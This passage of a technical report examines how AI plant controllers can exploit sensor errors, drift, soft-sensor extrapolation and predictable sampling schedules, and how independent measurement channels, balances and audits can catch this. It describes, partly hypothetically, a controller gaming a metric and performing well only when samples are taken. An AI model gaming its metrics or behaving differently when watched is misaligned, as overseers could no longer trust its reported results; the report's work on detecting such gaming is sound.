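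An optimizer tries both flows and keeps the one with the better readings. In this invented plant, meeting a cooling load of 250 tons takes 150 kW at the high flow and 155 kW at the low flow, so the plant truly uses 0.60 and 0.62 kW per ton. But the plant calculates its load from the flow reading, which is faulty at the low flow, so it records 262.5 tons and 0.59 kW per ton there. If the headline metric is energy per ton, the controller moves to the low flow. The records then show a saving of 1.6%, although the plant uses 3.3% more electricity.

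A controller can gain from a meter's errors without any information about the meter. It searches for settings that produce good readings, and a reading can be good because the plant is running well or because the error happens to be favourable.

### Random errors and the optimizer's curse

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose the controller measures power once at each of 20 settings. The true power is 500 kW at every setting, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kW. Some readings come out low by chance, and the controller picks the lowest.

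The size of this effect is easy to calculate. The largest of $n$ independent errors is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varphi$ as its density, the largest error is on average

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

standard deviations above zero. For $n = 20$ this is about 1.87. By symmetry, the lowest of the 20 readings averages about 481 kW, which looks like a saving of 3.7% although no setting saves anything.

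*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. Anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more. For three options, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations if the true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart (corrected from 0.22 in the original paper), and 0.07 if they are three apart. A plant that engineers have already tuned well is therefore more exposed, because its best settings perform almost equally well.

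Repeated readings cure this kind of error. With 25 readings at each setting, the standard deviation of the average falls from 10 kW to 2 kW, and the false saving falls from 3.7% to about 0.7%. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If engineers expect the true power use of the settings to vary with a standard deviation of 5 kW, a single reading deserves a weight of

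$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 10^2} = 0.2,$$

so a reading 19 kW below the average counts as a saving of about 4 kW.

In a live trial, random sensor errors are more likely to make a setting fall short of its predicted performance than to make the team misjudge it. The controller chooses the setting from old readings or predictions, but the team judges it by new readings, whose errors are independent of the choice. If the team then picks the best of several results, however, that result will tend to overstate the gain. For example, if the team tests six versions of a controller, none of which saves anything, and each measured saving has an independent error of 2 percentage points, the best result will on average show a saving of about 2.5%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses this bias for candidates that share the same observations, such as several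 machine-learning models scored on one validation set.

### Errors that depend on the operating point

The flow meter's error is different because it returns at every reading. If $u$ stands for a setting, $f(u)$ for its true value and $b(u)$ for the instrument's lasting error there, then

$$\text{reading} = f(u) + b(u) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Averaging many readings shrinks the noise but leaves $b(u)$ as it was. A thousand readings at each flow would still give about 0.59 kW per ton against 0.60, and everyone would be more confident in the wrong answer. New readings from the same meter do not help either, so the false saving survives into the trial's verdict.

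For a smooth objective without limits, the optimizer settles where

$$f'(u) + b'(u) = 0.$$

Sensor errors cause trouble when they vary with the settings. An error that is the same at every setting has $b'(u) = 0$ and does not change the optimizer's choice. A power meter that always reads 3% low is nearly as harmless, because it lowers both controllers' readings by the same proportion and leaves the percentage saving unchanged.

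In the chiller trials, the penalty for disagreement among the ten neural networks would probably miss a consistent sensor error. The penalty helps when data are scarce, because networks with different starting weights then tend to make different predictions. But all ten learned from the same sensors, so they would learn the same error and their predictions would agree.

Constant errors matter too once the controller runs up against a limit, because they shift the limit itself.

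### The 2 °F offset in the chiller trials

In an appendix on improvements that the AI discovered, Luo and colleagues describe how it handled two temperature sensors that gave different readings. Each chiller used a sensor at its outlet to hold its temperature setpoint, while a separate sensor on the shared supply pipe determined whether the water met the 45 °F limit. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a supply reading of 43 °F. When the AI was trying to make the supply water as warm as the limit allowed, it learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F.

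The paper counts this as a correct adjustment for a miscalibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was the one in error. The numbers fit just as well if the supply sensor was wrong, but that is this report's analysis, not a finding of the paper.

| Sensor error | True water temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | 43 °F | 45 °F |
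| Chiller sensor reads 1 °F high, supply sensor 1 °F low | 44 °F | 46 °F |
| Supply sensor reads 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F |

With the setpoint at 47 °F, every row has the same logged temperatures, 47 °F at the chiller and 45 °F in the supply pipe. The energy saving is also similar, because the water is 2 °F warmer than before in each case. That saves about 3% of the chiller's energy, by the rule of thumb from Zhao and colleagues' simulation. In the first row, the old setpoint had been cooling the water more than necessary, and the AI was right to stop it. In the last row, the AI was breaking the limit, but no record showed it.

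The sensors' positions are unlikely to explain the gap. Luo and colleagues point out that even perfectly calibrated sensors could differ because they measure the water in slightly different places. But chilled water normally warms slightly in the pipes, so the supply sensor would read higher than the chiller's, and here it read lower. Position could still explain the lower reading if another chiller was running and its colder water mixed in.

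A technician could settle the question by putting a freshly calibrated thermometer in the supply pipe next to the existing sensor while one chiller runs steadily at 47 °F. If the thermometer reads 45 °F, the AI's adjustment was correct. If it reads 47 °F, the AI's apparent gain came from a faulty supply sensor. An accuracy of 0.2 °F would be more than enough. The paper reports no such check. A permanent third sensor or a heat balance would also catch the fault if it developed later.

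The old rules were less exposed to a fault in the supply sensor. When someone sets the chiller to 45 °F, the chiller uses its own sensor to control the water temperature, and the supply sensor serves as a check. The AI controller treated the supply reading as correct and chose whatever chiller setpoint produced the desired supply reading, so a disagreement between the two sensors no longer gave any protection.

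### Drift and recalibration

The offset between the sensors also changed over time. When only one chiller runs, it provides all the supply water, so its outlet sensor and the supply sensor should show nearly the same temperature. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other for such periods and found that they did not always match. In one plot, the relationship jumps at the point where technicians recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

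A recalibration like this helps show which sensor was wrong. If the two readings agree after a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, that sensor was probably at fault. If they still differ, the supply sensor may be wrong.

Drift in a constrained sensor can make a controller appear to improve. Suppose the supply sensor's reading falls by 0.1 °F a week relative to the true temperature. After 13 weeks, an AI controller that keeps the reading at 45 °F will deliver water 1.3 °F too warm, which saves about 2% of the chiller's energy. If the old rules use the chiller's own sensor to control the temperature, their water stays as cold as before, and the AI's advantage grows each week. The savings in the chiller trials did grow over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model was learning from more data, that the team had fixed software faults, or that the autumn weather left more room for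 savings. Nothing in the paper indicates that drift contributed, but it can't be ruled out from the savings curve alone.

Recalibrating a sensor can make a setpoint that used to work cause a breach. If the sensor on the chiller set to 47 °F had been reading high and a technician corrects it, the same setpoint now produces warmer water, at a true 47 °F. The supply sensor then registers a breach, and the plant may fall back to the old rules. The model may adapt slowly because it retrains daily on all its past data, and a day adds only about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from a month.

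If the technician instead corrects a supply sensor that had been reading low, water that registered as 45 °F yesterday registers as 47 °F today. The controller has to cool it by another 2 °F, and part of the saving disappears. That part had come from breaking the limit, but the trial team may think the new calibration upset a good controller. The team should therefore record the date of every calibration and the reading before and after.

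### Soft sensors outside their range

An optimizer can also make a soft sensor less accurate by changing how the plant runs, even if every physical instrument works perfectly. Engineers usually fit soft sensors to records of past operation, so the estimates are reliable only when the plant runs much as it did then.

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) uses a distillation column that separates methanol from water. At constant pressure, a lower temperature at the top of the column means purer methanol, so operators can judge purity from that temperature. Suppose a plant has always run at nearly constant pressure, and its soft sensor estimates purity from the top temperature. An AI controller then lowers the pressure to save energy. A 5% reduction lowers the boiling point of methanol by about 1.4 °C, so the top temperature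 falls and the soft sensor's purity estimate rises. The controller can then cut the heating until the estimate is back at its limit, but by then the real product is below specification.

Adding pressure as an input would help only if pressure had varied enough in the old data for the model to learn its effect. Kubosawa and colleagues propose estimating the plant's internal state with a simulator based on physical laws, and in a test at a real plant its estimates were consistent with the measured values. But an optimizer can exploit flaws in a simulator too, as the impossible free cooling in Zhao and colleagues' simulation showed.

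The usual test of a soft sensor doesn't protect against this. According to Lawrence and colleagues, engineers fit the model on one part of their past data and check it on another, but both parts come from the plant as it ran under the old rules. After a further check online, the soft sensor can supply the measurement for a control loop. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors in their survey update themselves as new data arrive. Laboratory samples of product quality typically come once per eight-hour shift or once a day, so an optimizer that acts every few minutes can run the plant for hours under conditions where nobody has checked the estimate.

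Plants commonly correct a soft sensor by shifting its output towards the latest laboratory result, which Lawrence and colleagues call bias updating. This corrects the estimate at the current operating point, but it only subtracts a constant from $b(u)$. It doesn't change the slope $b'(u)$, which draws the optimizer towards the wrong settings. Their survey also describes *modifier adaptation*, which addresses the slope by using plant measurements to correct the gradients in the optimizer's model of costs and constraints. Engineers have applied it to gas compressors and fuel cells. It needs measurements at several nearby settings, because one sample is not enough to estimate a slope.

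Such models have failed in service in air pollution monitoring. Some industrial plants estimate their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain, from process data instead of measuring them in the stack. *Long-term Evaluation of Machine Learning Based Methods for Air Emission Monitoring* (Si, Wiens and Du, 2025) followed six NOx models for 28 months. The two most complex models had typical errors of 0.23 and 0.26 kg per hour in training, which rose to 0.51 and 0.57 kg per hour during the monitoring period. The study found that predictions became inaccurate when input sensors drifted or when inputs left the ranges common in the training data. Some predictions fell below the accuracy that regulators require. The error figures are safer evidence than the official accuracy audits, because the abstract contains conflicting audit results. In one place the best model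 passed two of three audits, and in another all six models failed all three.

Such a model can look good at first. In an earlier paper, *Development of a predictive emissions model*, Si and Du (2020) trained a NOx model for a boiler in Alberta on about 202,000 samples and tested it on another 50,000. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured values, and it passed all the statistical tests for precision in the US rules. Those tests used data much like the training data, whereas the later study covered more than two years of use.

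Simpler models may be more reliable. In the 28-month study, a method of moderate complexity had the smallest long-term error. *Indirect NOx Emission Monitoring in Natural Gas Fired Boilers* (Korpela, Kumpulainen and colleagues) compared linear models with three nonlinear methods in two 43 MW boilers and judged the linear ones the most applicable. A simple model also has fewer falsely low estimates for an optimizer to find, though neither study tested this. Both studies were about monitoring, so they show how estimates go wrong in ordinary operation. A controller that searches for low estimates could make the errors larger, and would tend to make the estimates too low.

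*Performance Specification 16* (2023), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), requires plants that use a model to estimate emissions to define an "operating envelope", the minimum and maximum of every input for which they have shown that the model works. Estimates from outside the envelope do not count as evidence of compliance, even if every sensor is working properly. An operator who certified a model at 80 to 100% of a unit's range and wants to run the unit at 50 to 100% has to test the model again. The plant must also recertify the model if a new operating mode could significantly change emissions, and an AI controller might well introduce such a mode.

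A trial team could apply this rule to any soft sensor by recording the range of each input under the baseline controller and flagging every estimate made from inputs outside those ranges. This check misses new combinations of familiar values. Five inputs that can each be high or low have 32 combinations, and the baseline controller may have produced only a few. An AI controller could keep every input within its range and still run the plant in a combination that is missing from the soft sensor's training data, so the team should also measure how far each new state is from the nearest one in that data.

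### Drift, learned use and errors the controller creates

Sensor errors can benefit an AI controller in three ways, and a trial team has to look for each differently. In *passive drift*, the error changes over time regardless of which controller runs the plant. Alternating the controllers daily, as the chiller trials did, largely removes the effect of this drift if neither controller acts on the sensor, because the error is nearly the same on neighbouring days.

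With *learned use of an offset*, the sensor error already exists and the AI chooses settings that take advantage of it. The 47 °F setpoint is an example, whichever sensor was wrong. Alternating the controllers does not remove the effect, because only the AI uses the offset and the resulting saving counts as the AI's. Learned use can also be legitimate, because if the chiller's sensor was wrong, the AI corrected a real fault in the plant. The pattern in the data therefore does not establish that the learned use is a problem until someone finds out which sensor was right.

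The controller can also create an error by *changing the sensor's surroundings*. Luo and colleagues report no such case, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the supply sensor sits just after the point where the pipes from two chillers join, before their water has mixed fully. The first chiller's water contributes 70% of the reading and the second's 30%, although both supply the same flow. If the AI sets the first chiller to 43 °F and the second to 49 °F, the mixed water is at 46 °F, but the sensor reads 44.8 °F and the plant appears to meet its 45 °F limit. The AI in the chiller trials could set each chiller's temperature separately, so a similar controller could find this combination while exploring and keep it because the predicted energy use is lower.

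This sensor reads correctly as long as both chillers run at the same temperature. A technician who removed it from the pipe and tested it in an ice bath would find nothing wrong with it.

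## Independent measurement channels

A second thermometer beside the supply sensor in the last example would also read 44.8 °F, even if it came from another manufacturer and were perfectly calibrated, because it would sit in the same unmixed water. A thermometer further down the pipe, where the water has mixed, would read 46 °F and reveal the breach. If the supply sensor had drifted instead, the thermometer right beside it would have been good enough. Two measurements are therefore independent with respect to a particular fault if that fault cannot distort both in the same way.

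### What two measurements can share

To find out which faults a second measurement can reveal, a trial team can list what it has in common with the first.

| What two measurements can share | Example of a problem that affects both | Do two identical thermometers side by side share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A defect in one production batch | Yes |
| Location | Unmixed water at that point in the pipe | Yes |
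| Physical principle | Heat that reaches the probe through its metal housing | Yes |
| Calibration standard | A reference thermometer that reads 2 °F low | Yes, if one technician calibrates both against it |
| Estimating model | A wrong formula for the cooling load | Yes, if both feed the same calculation |
| Data path | Wrong scaling in the building management system | Yes, if both connect to it |
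| Visibility to the controller | The AI picks settings that make the readings look good | Yes, if the AI reads both |

A second identical sensor can fail on all seven counts. It still catches a loose wire, or drift in one of the two sensors, but it is much less useful than it seems because of what it shares with the first.

Suppose a trial uses two identical thermometers, each with a 5% chance of developing a serious fault. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both thermometers go wrong is 0.25%. But if one fault in ten has a shared cause, such as a bad calibration, that affects every thermometer, the chance nearly triples to about 0.7%, with 0.5% from the shared cause and 0.2% from coincidence. Adding a third identical thermometer reduces the risk that all are wrong only to about 0.5%, because the shared cause affects that one too. Spending the same money on a different kind of measurement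 would reduce the risk more.

### The options and what they cost

The delays and costs below are rough and vary between plants.

| Channel | Strength | Weakness | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor of another physical type | Runs continuously and fails in other ways | Often ends up on the same data path | Seconds | Moderate, mostly once |
| Laboratory sample | Finds what no installed probe detects | Describes one moment | Hours to days | Low per sample, but it adds up |
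| Billing meter | Belongs to the supplier | Covers the whole site | Minutes to a month | Almost nothing |
| Portable reference instrument | Fresh calibration and its own logger | Measures only during visits | Minutes | A technician's time |
| Inspection of equipment | Shows wear and fouling directly | Rarely shows when the damage happened | Months | High if the machine has to stop |
| Customer quality data | Judges the product as delivered | Many customers never report a problem | Weeks | Low |
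| Remote sensing | Covers places without instruments | Usually indirect | Hours to days | Data often free, processing expensive |

For water flow, a clamp-on ultrasonic meter could serve as the sensor of a different physical type. It times sound pulses through the pipe wall, so a technician can fit it without opening the pipe. Many installed meters calculate flow from the pressure drop across a restriction. Wear on the restriction can distort their readings but would not affect the ultrasonic one. If the team connects the new meter to a separate logger, its readings also take a different data path, which the controller cannot see.

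Portable instruments suit faults that develop slowly. EPA (2016) requires plants that estimate their emissions with a soft sensor to audit the sensor every quarter against a portable analyser or an official reference method. A trial team could make similar checks at the start, middle and end of a trial, and these should cover the settings that the AI has come to use most.

If the two controllers take turns on the same machine, inspection can't separate their effects. A plant with two identical chillers could instead assign one to each controller for the whole trial and compare the tubes afterwards. Customer data come late too. A buyer who tests cement for strength after 28 days uses a laboratory, samples and instruments that the plant's controller cannot affect, but the kiln has run for another four weeks by the time of the test.

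Measurements that look unrelated can share a standard, as satellite monitoring of air pollution shows. An article in Resources examines whether satellites could supplement the ground monitors that measure fine particles in US air. An approved ground monitor costs $15,000 to $50,000, and only 21% of counties had one. Satellites cover the whole country but cannot measure under cloud. They measure how much sunlight the whole column of air blocks, and researchers convert this into a ground-level concentration using a model that they calibrate against the ground monitors.

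If all the ground monitors read 5% low, the satellite estimates would tend to be low too. The satellite is therefore a good check on places without monitors, but it is poor at checking the monitors' own calibration. The estimates also depend on which calibration is used. Estimates with a worldwide calibration were too high in the most polluted US locations, and a North American calibration removed that bias but left small underestimates there.

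### Two readings, three readings and a heat balance

Suppose two thermometers measure the same water, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 °F. Their difference then has a standard uncertainty of

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28\ \text{°F},$$

so two healthy thermometers differ by more than about 0.55 °F only 5% of the time. If one reads 45 °F and the other 47 °F, at least one of them is wrong, but the readings do not show which.

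With a third thermometer, the team can tell which one is faulty, as long as only one is. Readings of 45.0, 47.1 and 46.9 °F suggest that the first is wrong. But if the other two were calibrated against the same faulty reference, the team would blame the only correct thermometer.

A physical balance can replace the third thermometer. The heat that a chiller takes out of the chilled water, plus the electrical energy its compressor uses, has to leave through the condenser water (apart from small losses to the room):

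$$Q_{\text{condenser}} = Q_{\text{chilled}} + P.$$

Suppose two thermometers at a chiller's outlet disagree by 2 °F, as in the chiller trials, with one reading 47 °F and the other 45 °F. Water returns to the chiller at 57 °F and 1,200 gallons per minute, and the compressor draws 300 kW. If the water leaves at 47 °F, the chiller is removing 500 tons of heat (1,758 kW), and the condenser water should carry away that heat plus the compressor's 300 kW, or 2,058 kW. If it leaves at 45 °F, the chiller is removing 600 tons (2,110 kW), and the condenser water should carry away 2,410 kW. A measurement of 2,080 kW in the condenser water would show that the thermometer reading 47 °F is right.

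With uncertainties of 0.2 °F for each thermometer and 2% for each flow meter, the balance has an uncertainty of about 100 kW. The two explanations differ by 352 kW, so we can use the balance to distinguish them fairly well. A disagreement of half a degree would change the result by only 88 kW, which is too little for the balance to resolve.

### A flow balance in numbers

The same reasoning works for flows, and the arithmetic shows how small a fault a balance can reveal. In this invented example, a main pipe supplies two buildings, and each pipe has a meter. Uncertainties are standard deviations, and all figures are in gallons per minute.

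| Meter | Reading | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Main pipe | 1,200 | 12 |
| Building A | 690 | 8 |
| Building B | 459 | 9 |

What enters must leave, so with perfect meters and no leak the main reading would equal the sum of the other two. Here the imbalance is

$$r = 1{,}200 - 690 - 459 = 51,$$

and its standard uncertainty is

$$S = \sqrt{12^2 + 8^2 + 9^2} = 17.$$

The imbalance is three times its uncertainty. Properly working meters would produce one that large about 0.3% of the time, so there is probably a leak or a faulty meter. Engineers call this test *gross-error detection*.

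An alarm set at 1.96 times the uncertainty, or 33 gallons per minute, goes off falsely 5% of the time. It would catch a leak of 33 gallons per minute about half the time. A leak or meter error has to reach $(1.96 + 1.28) \times 17 \approx 55$ gallons per minute, or 4.6% of the main flow, to have a 90% chance of being detected. The flow meter that gave the controller wrong readings in the previous section was off by 30 gallons per minute, and this balance would miss an error of that size more than half the time.

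Comparing the average imbalance under the two controllers cancels any calibration errors that stay constant, which averaging over many days alone does not do. Only the daily scatter remains. If that scatter is 3 gallons per minute and each controller runs for 20 days, the standard error of the difference is $3\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.95$. The team would then have a 90% chance of detecting a change of about 3 gallons per minute instead of 55.

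Such a change would suggest that a meter reads differently at the flows the AI tends to set. If the controllers alternate daily, a leak would instead appear under both of them once it had opened.

*Data reconciliation* goes one step further and adjusts the readings until they balance. It changes the least certain readings most. For a single balance, each meter's adjustment is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{S^2}\, r,$$

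where $\sigma_i$ is that meter's uncertainty. The adjustment is downwards for the main meter and upwards for the other two. In the example, the main flow falls by 25.4 to 1,174.6, building A rises by 11.3 to 701.3, and building B rises by 14.3 to 473.3. If the errors are only small random ones, the adjusted values are better estimates than the readings. If one meter has failed, the method spreads its error over all three and makes two good readings worse, so the test for gross errors should come first.

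One balance can detect a fault but not locate it. Each of the three adjustments is exactly three times the size expected from healthy meters, so none of them stands out. A second balance that shares only some of the meters can help locate the fault. Suppose the water leaves building B through a return pipe whose meter reads 505, with an uncertainty of 12. The meter at the building's inlet reads 459, and the difference of 46 is about three times its uncertainty of 15. Both balances fail, and the inlet meter is the only one they share. The other meters agree with each other, since 1,200 minus 690 is 510, close to the 505 that returns, so the inlet meter reads about 50 too low.

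Balances can miss errors too. If one faulty test rig made all the meters read 3% high, every balance would still close. Balances also can't check quantities that don't enter them, such as the humidity of the rooms.

### Reference audits in the US emission rules

Regulators have long had to judge plants by instruments that the plants run themselves, as they do under Part 75 of the US air pollution rules. According to EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources*, Part 75 requires plants to monitor sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide continuously, mostly with analysers and flow meters in the stack. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) traces these rules to the Acid Rain Program in 1993, and other emissions trading programmes have since adopted them. Under emissions trading, a plant that reports less pollution needs fewer allowances, so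 a monitor that reads low saves it money.

The tests become more independent as they become rarer. In the rules as J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) reprints them, the main ones are:

- every day, a calibration test, in which a gas analyser has to read a gas of known concentration correctly;
- every quarter, a linearity check of the pollutant analysers at three concentrations;
- every two quarters of operation, a relative accuracy test audit, in which testers measure the stack with a separate reference method.

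Calibration gas can show that an analyser is wrong, but not that its probe is sampling an unrepresentative part of the stack. For that reason, J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023) requires the probe to be placed where its readings represent the plant's total emissions, and an audit tests whether they do.

For soft sensors, EPA defines relative accuracy as the average difference from the reference method plus a margin for statistical uncertainty, divided by the average reference value. In an invented example with nine comparison runs, the differences average 4 parts per million with a standard deviation of 3, so the margin is 2.3. If the average reference value is 100, the relative accuracy is 6.3%. Under Part 75, a result of 7.5% or lower makes the next audit due after four quarters instead of two.

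The daily and quarterly tests both use calibration gas as their standard, so if a bottle's label is wrong, both can pass while the monitor reads low. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) addresses this with checks on the gases and minimum standards for the testers. The reference thermometer that a trial team's technician brings can have the same problem, and few teams would think to check it.

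Part 75 also normally requires flow monitors to be audited at two loads every year, and at three loads at least every twenty quarters. A plant may audit them at a single load if it has run at one level for at least 85% of the time. Gas analysers need an audit only at normal load. As with soft sensors, a past audit may not cover the loads at which an AI controller tends to run the plant.

Each quarter, the plant checks its stack flow monitor against its output, usually measured in megawatts. It divides gas flow by output for hours when the load was within 10% of the average at the last audit, and compares the result with the ratio at that audit. The check needs at least 168 such hours. If the average deviation exceeds a limit of 10 to 20%, depending on the plant's size and the data used, the plant investigates or runs a new audit. The check would miss small errors, but the output meter has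 almost nothing in common with the flow monitor.

EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022) describes further checks made after a plant submits its data. These look for values that repeat for long periods and for a steady fall in carbon dioxide, which can mean that air is leaking into the sampling line. A leak dilutes the pollutants along with the carbon dioxide, so the fall can be a sign that the pollutant readings are also too low. EPA also compares some of the data with what plants report to other agencies and picks some plants for audit at random.

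The rules let a technician adjust or repair a monitor just before an audit, although nobody may adjust it during the audit beyond the routine daily calibration. An operator may also repeat an audit as often as necessary to qualify for less frequent testing. A monitor that meets the 7.5% threshold in only 30% of independent attempts has a 66% chance of meeting it at least once in three. The operator must keep a record of every attempt on site, which limits abuse but doesn't prevent it. In a live trial, the team should fix the number of audits in advance. It also needs the readings from before each adjustment, because otherwise the audit tests the monitor in a different condition from the one in which it produced the trial data.

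### Why safety instruments are separate

The process-industry standard IEC 61511 deals with a similar problem, but for protection instead of evidence. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which carries out safety trips. If both relied on one pressure sensor and that sensor read low, the control system could drive the pressure up and the safety system would not react.

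The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives the standard's reasons for keeping the control and safety systems apart. Separation reduces common-cause failures and lets engineers change the control system without touching the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it from changes to the control system's functions or data, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are properly designed. The separation requirements cover sensors, valves and other final elements, the computers that run the logic, and the wiring.

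The standard in IEC (2003) turns this into fairly concrete rules. Each field device needs its own wiring to the safety system, with a few exceptions. Smart sensors need write protection to prevent accidental remote changes. Incorrect information from the control system must not compromise safety, and the calculated probability of failure must include common causes. For one class of safety computer, the assessment must show that the system uses no artificial intelligence. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition of the standard.

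In practice, plants separate the two systems to different degrees. The 61508 Association describes "air-gapped" systems with separate computers, networks, software and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. Other plants add a simple data link, put both systems on a common network, or run both on the same computer. The association reports that integrated systems are increasingly common, though fully combined ones are still rare. It warns that, in more integrated designs, the same person or team may engineer and maintain both systems. Someone who misunderstands a sensor can then make the same mistake in both systems, even if their sensors have nothing in common.

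A plant that follows the standard may already have a second set of sensors, with separate wiring, that the AI does not read. The safety system may pass data to other systems as long as this cannot affect its safety functions, so a one-way copy of its readings to the trial team's logger would be a cheap independent channel. The AI must not receive this copy, though. A safety sensor may also be too coarse to detect small changes, because it is designed to react near a dangerous limit. And if one technician calibrates both sets with the same reference instrument, an error in that instrument would affect both.

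### Air monitoring on one day in six

A measurement can be independent in every way listed above and still miss harm that happens when nobody is measuring. The best evidence comes from Zou (2021), who in *Unwatched Pollution* studied US sites that measured outdoor airborne particles on only one day in six. A national agency published the monitoring calendar before each year began, so local governments and firms knew which days would be measured.

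The gaps were there to save money. A site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and about $41,000 if it measured every day. Too much pollution on the measured days could lead to stricter rules for local factories and a loss of federal highway money.

To see the other five days, Zou used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites in 563 counties. The satellite passed at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much the particles dimmed the sunlight in squares of 10 by 10 km. Zou used this quantity directly instead of converting it to a ground concentration, so the comparison did not depend on the ground monitors' calibration. In simplified form, the analysis was

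$$\ln(\text{particles}_{st}) = \beta \cdot \text{off}_{st} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{st},$$

where $\text{off}_{st}$ is 1 if site $s$ had no measurement scheduled on day $t$ and 0 if it had. Since weather and weekly routines do not follow a six-day cycle, $\beta$ should be zero unless people respond to the calendar.

Pollution was about the same on the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one, a gap of 1.6%. Controlling for weather, season and day of the week did not change the estimate. If particles at ground level followed the same pattern all day, a monitor running one day in six would understate the true average by about 1.3%. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it vanished when the air had recently been clean.

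Several comparisons make a coincidence unlikely. Satellite data showed no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

Zou also found part of the mechanism. On days when the monitors ran, local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. These manufacturers usually run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift production between days more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock. The evidence on manufacturers is a correlation and doesn't show that any particular factory timed its emissions.

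### When a controller can infer the schedule

The people in this study knew the calendar and had reasons to care about the result. A plant controller can produce the same pattern without knowledge or intent if the samples affect its reward, some input predicts when they occur, and it can change the plant quickly.

Suppose a technician takes a product sample at 8:00 in every shift, and the controller loses reward for each sample that fails. The controller also receives the time of day, because electricity prices depend on it. In its training data, poor quality reduces reward at 8:00 but not at 11:00. The policy that earns the most reward is then to raise quality shortly before the sample and save energy for the rest of the shift. If good quality lasts for one hour in eight, every sample passes while seven-eighths of the product is worse than recorded. None of the live trials discussed so far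 reports this behaviour, but it is a risk to design against.

Even without the clock among its inputs, a controller may be able to detect when samples are taken, because a sampling valve can cause a small pressure drop or an operator may hold the plant steady before each sample. Keeping the laboratory results out of the reward more reliably removes the incentive to behave differently at those times, which is one reason to withhold a guard variable. But laboratory results often correct a soft sensor, and controllers that optimize the soft sensor's estimate are still affected by them.

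Sampling at random times gives the controller no pattern to learn. It also prevents samples from always falling in, say, the coolest hour of the day. If quality is poor in a tenth of all hours, 29 samples at random times have only about a 5% chance of missing every poor hour, whereas any number of samples at a fixed time of day could miss them all. The schedule should also be unpredictable to the engineers, who might otherwise retune the controller before a sample.

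Zou notes that random schedules are hard to run for air monitors that need field and laboratory work, and that a schedule fixed in advance might leak. Another remedy is to measure more often. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a response at some of these sites, which were far from any daily monitor.

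A trial team can also choose a measurement that accumulates over time. Resources points out that polluting while the monitors are off would achieve little if particles stayed in the air for several days, because they would still be there when the monitors started. Similarly, if an automatic sampler draws a little wastewater into one bottle every few minutes, a controller can't fix the sample by treating the water well only in the last hour before collection. The mixed sample hides short peaks, so a team that worries about those also needs a continuous sensor or single samples taken at random times.

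## Signs that the controller is exploiting a measurement gap

Once a trial has independent channels, some of their readings will disagree with the rest of the data, and the team has to find out why. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of a simulated humanoid robot, uses the term *proxy divergence* for cases where the computed metric indicates success but the physical target is absent. Such a divergence can leave several kinds of trace in plant data. Each kind can also have a harmless cause, so each needs a test whose result would differ if the cause were harmless.

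### The headline metric improves but a withheld measurement does not

A real saving should appear in every sound measurement of the same quantity. If the chiller plant's own power meters show 40 kW less under AI control, but the supplier's billing meter shows only 5 kW less for the whole site, the team needs both sets of readings for the same periods under both controllers to interpret the difference. It also needs to know how much each set varies when nothing changes.

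The billing meter may be too coarse, because a 40 kW saving is easily lost in the fluctuations of a site that draws 2,000 kW. The team can check by switching a 40 kW load, such as an electric heater, on and off at random times for a few days. If the billing meter registers the heater, it would have registered the saving too, and the missing 35 kW needs another explanation. For example, the fans in the buildings may be working harder.

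A withheld guard variable, such as humidity, getting worse as the saving grows is a sign that the controller is exploiting a measurement gap. The guard variable does not have to improve along with the headline metric.

### How often it happened in optical experiments

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, counted such cases when language models ran optical experiments. At each step a model chose an action, such as projecting a new light pattern, and received feedback. The researchers kept three kinds of result apart:

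- a performance score, which the model always saw;
- a set of residuals, each measuring how far the data departed from one physical condition, which the model saw only in some runs;
- the true physical performance, which the researchers calculated afterwards against a reference that the model never saw.

There were three tasks. In beam shaping, the model adjusted a mask that shapes laser light into a target pattern. In structured-light reconstruction, it projected patterns onto an object and worked out the object's shape from camera images. In interferometry, it reconstructed the phase of light waves from the fringes they form when they overlap.

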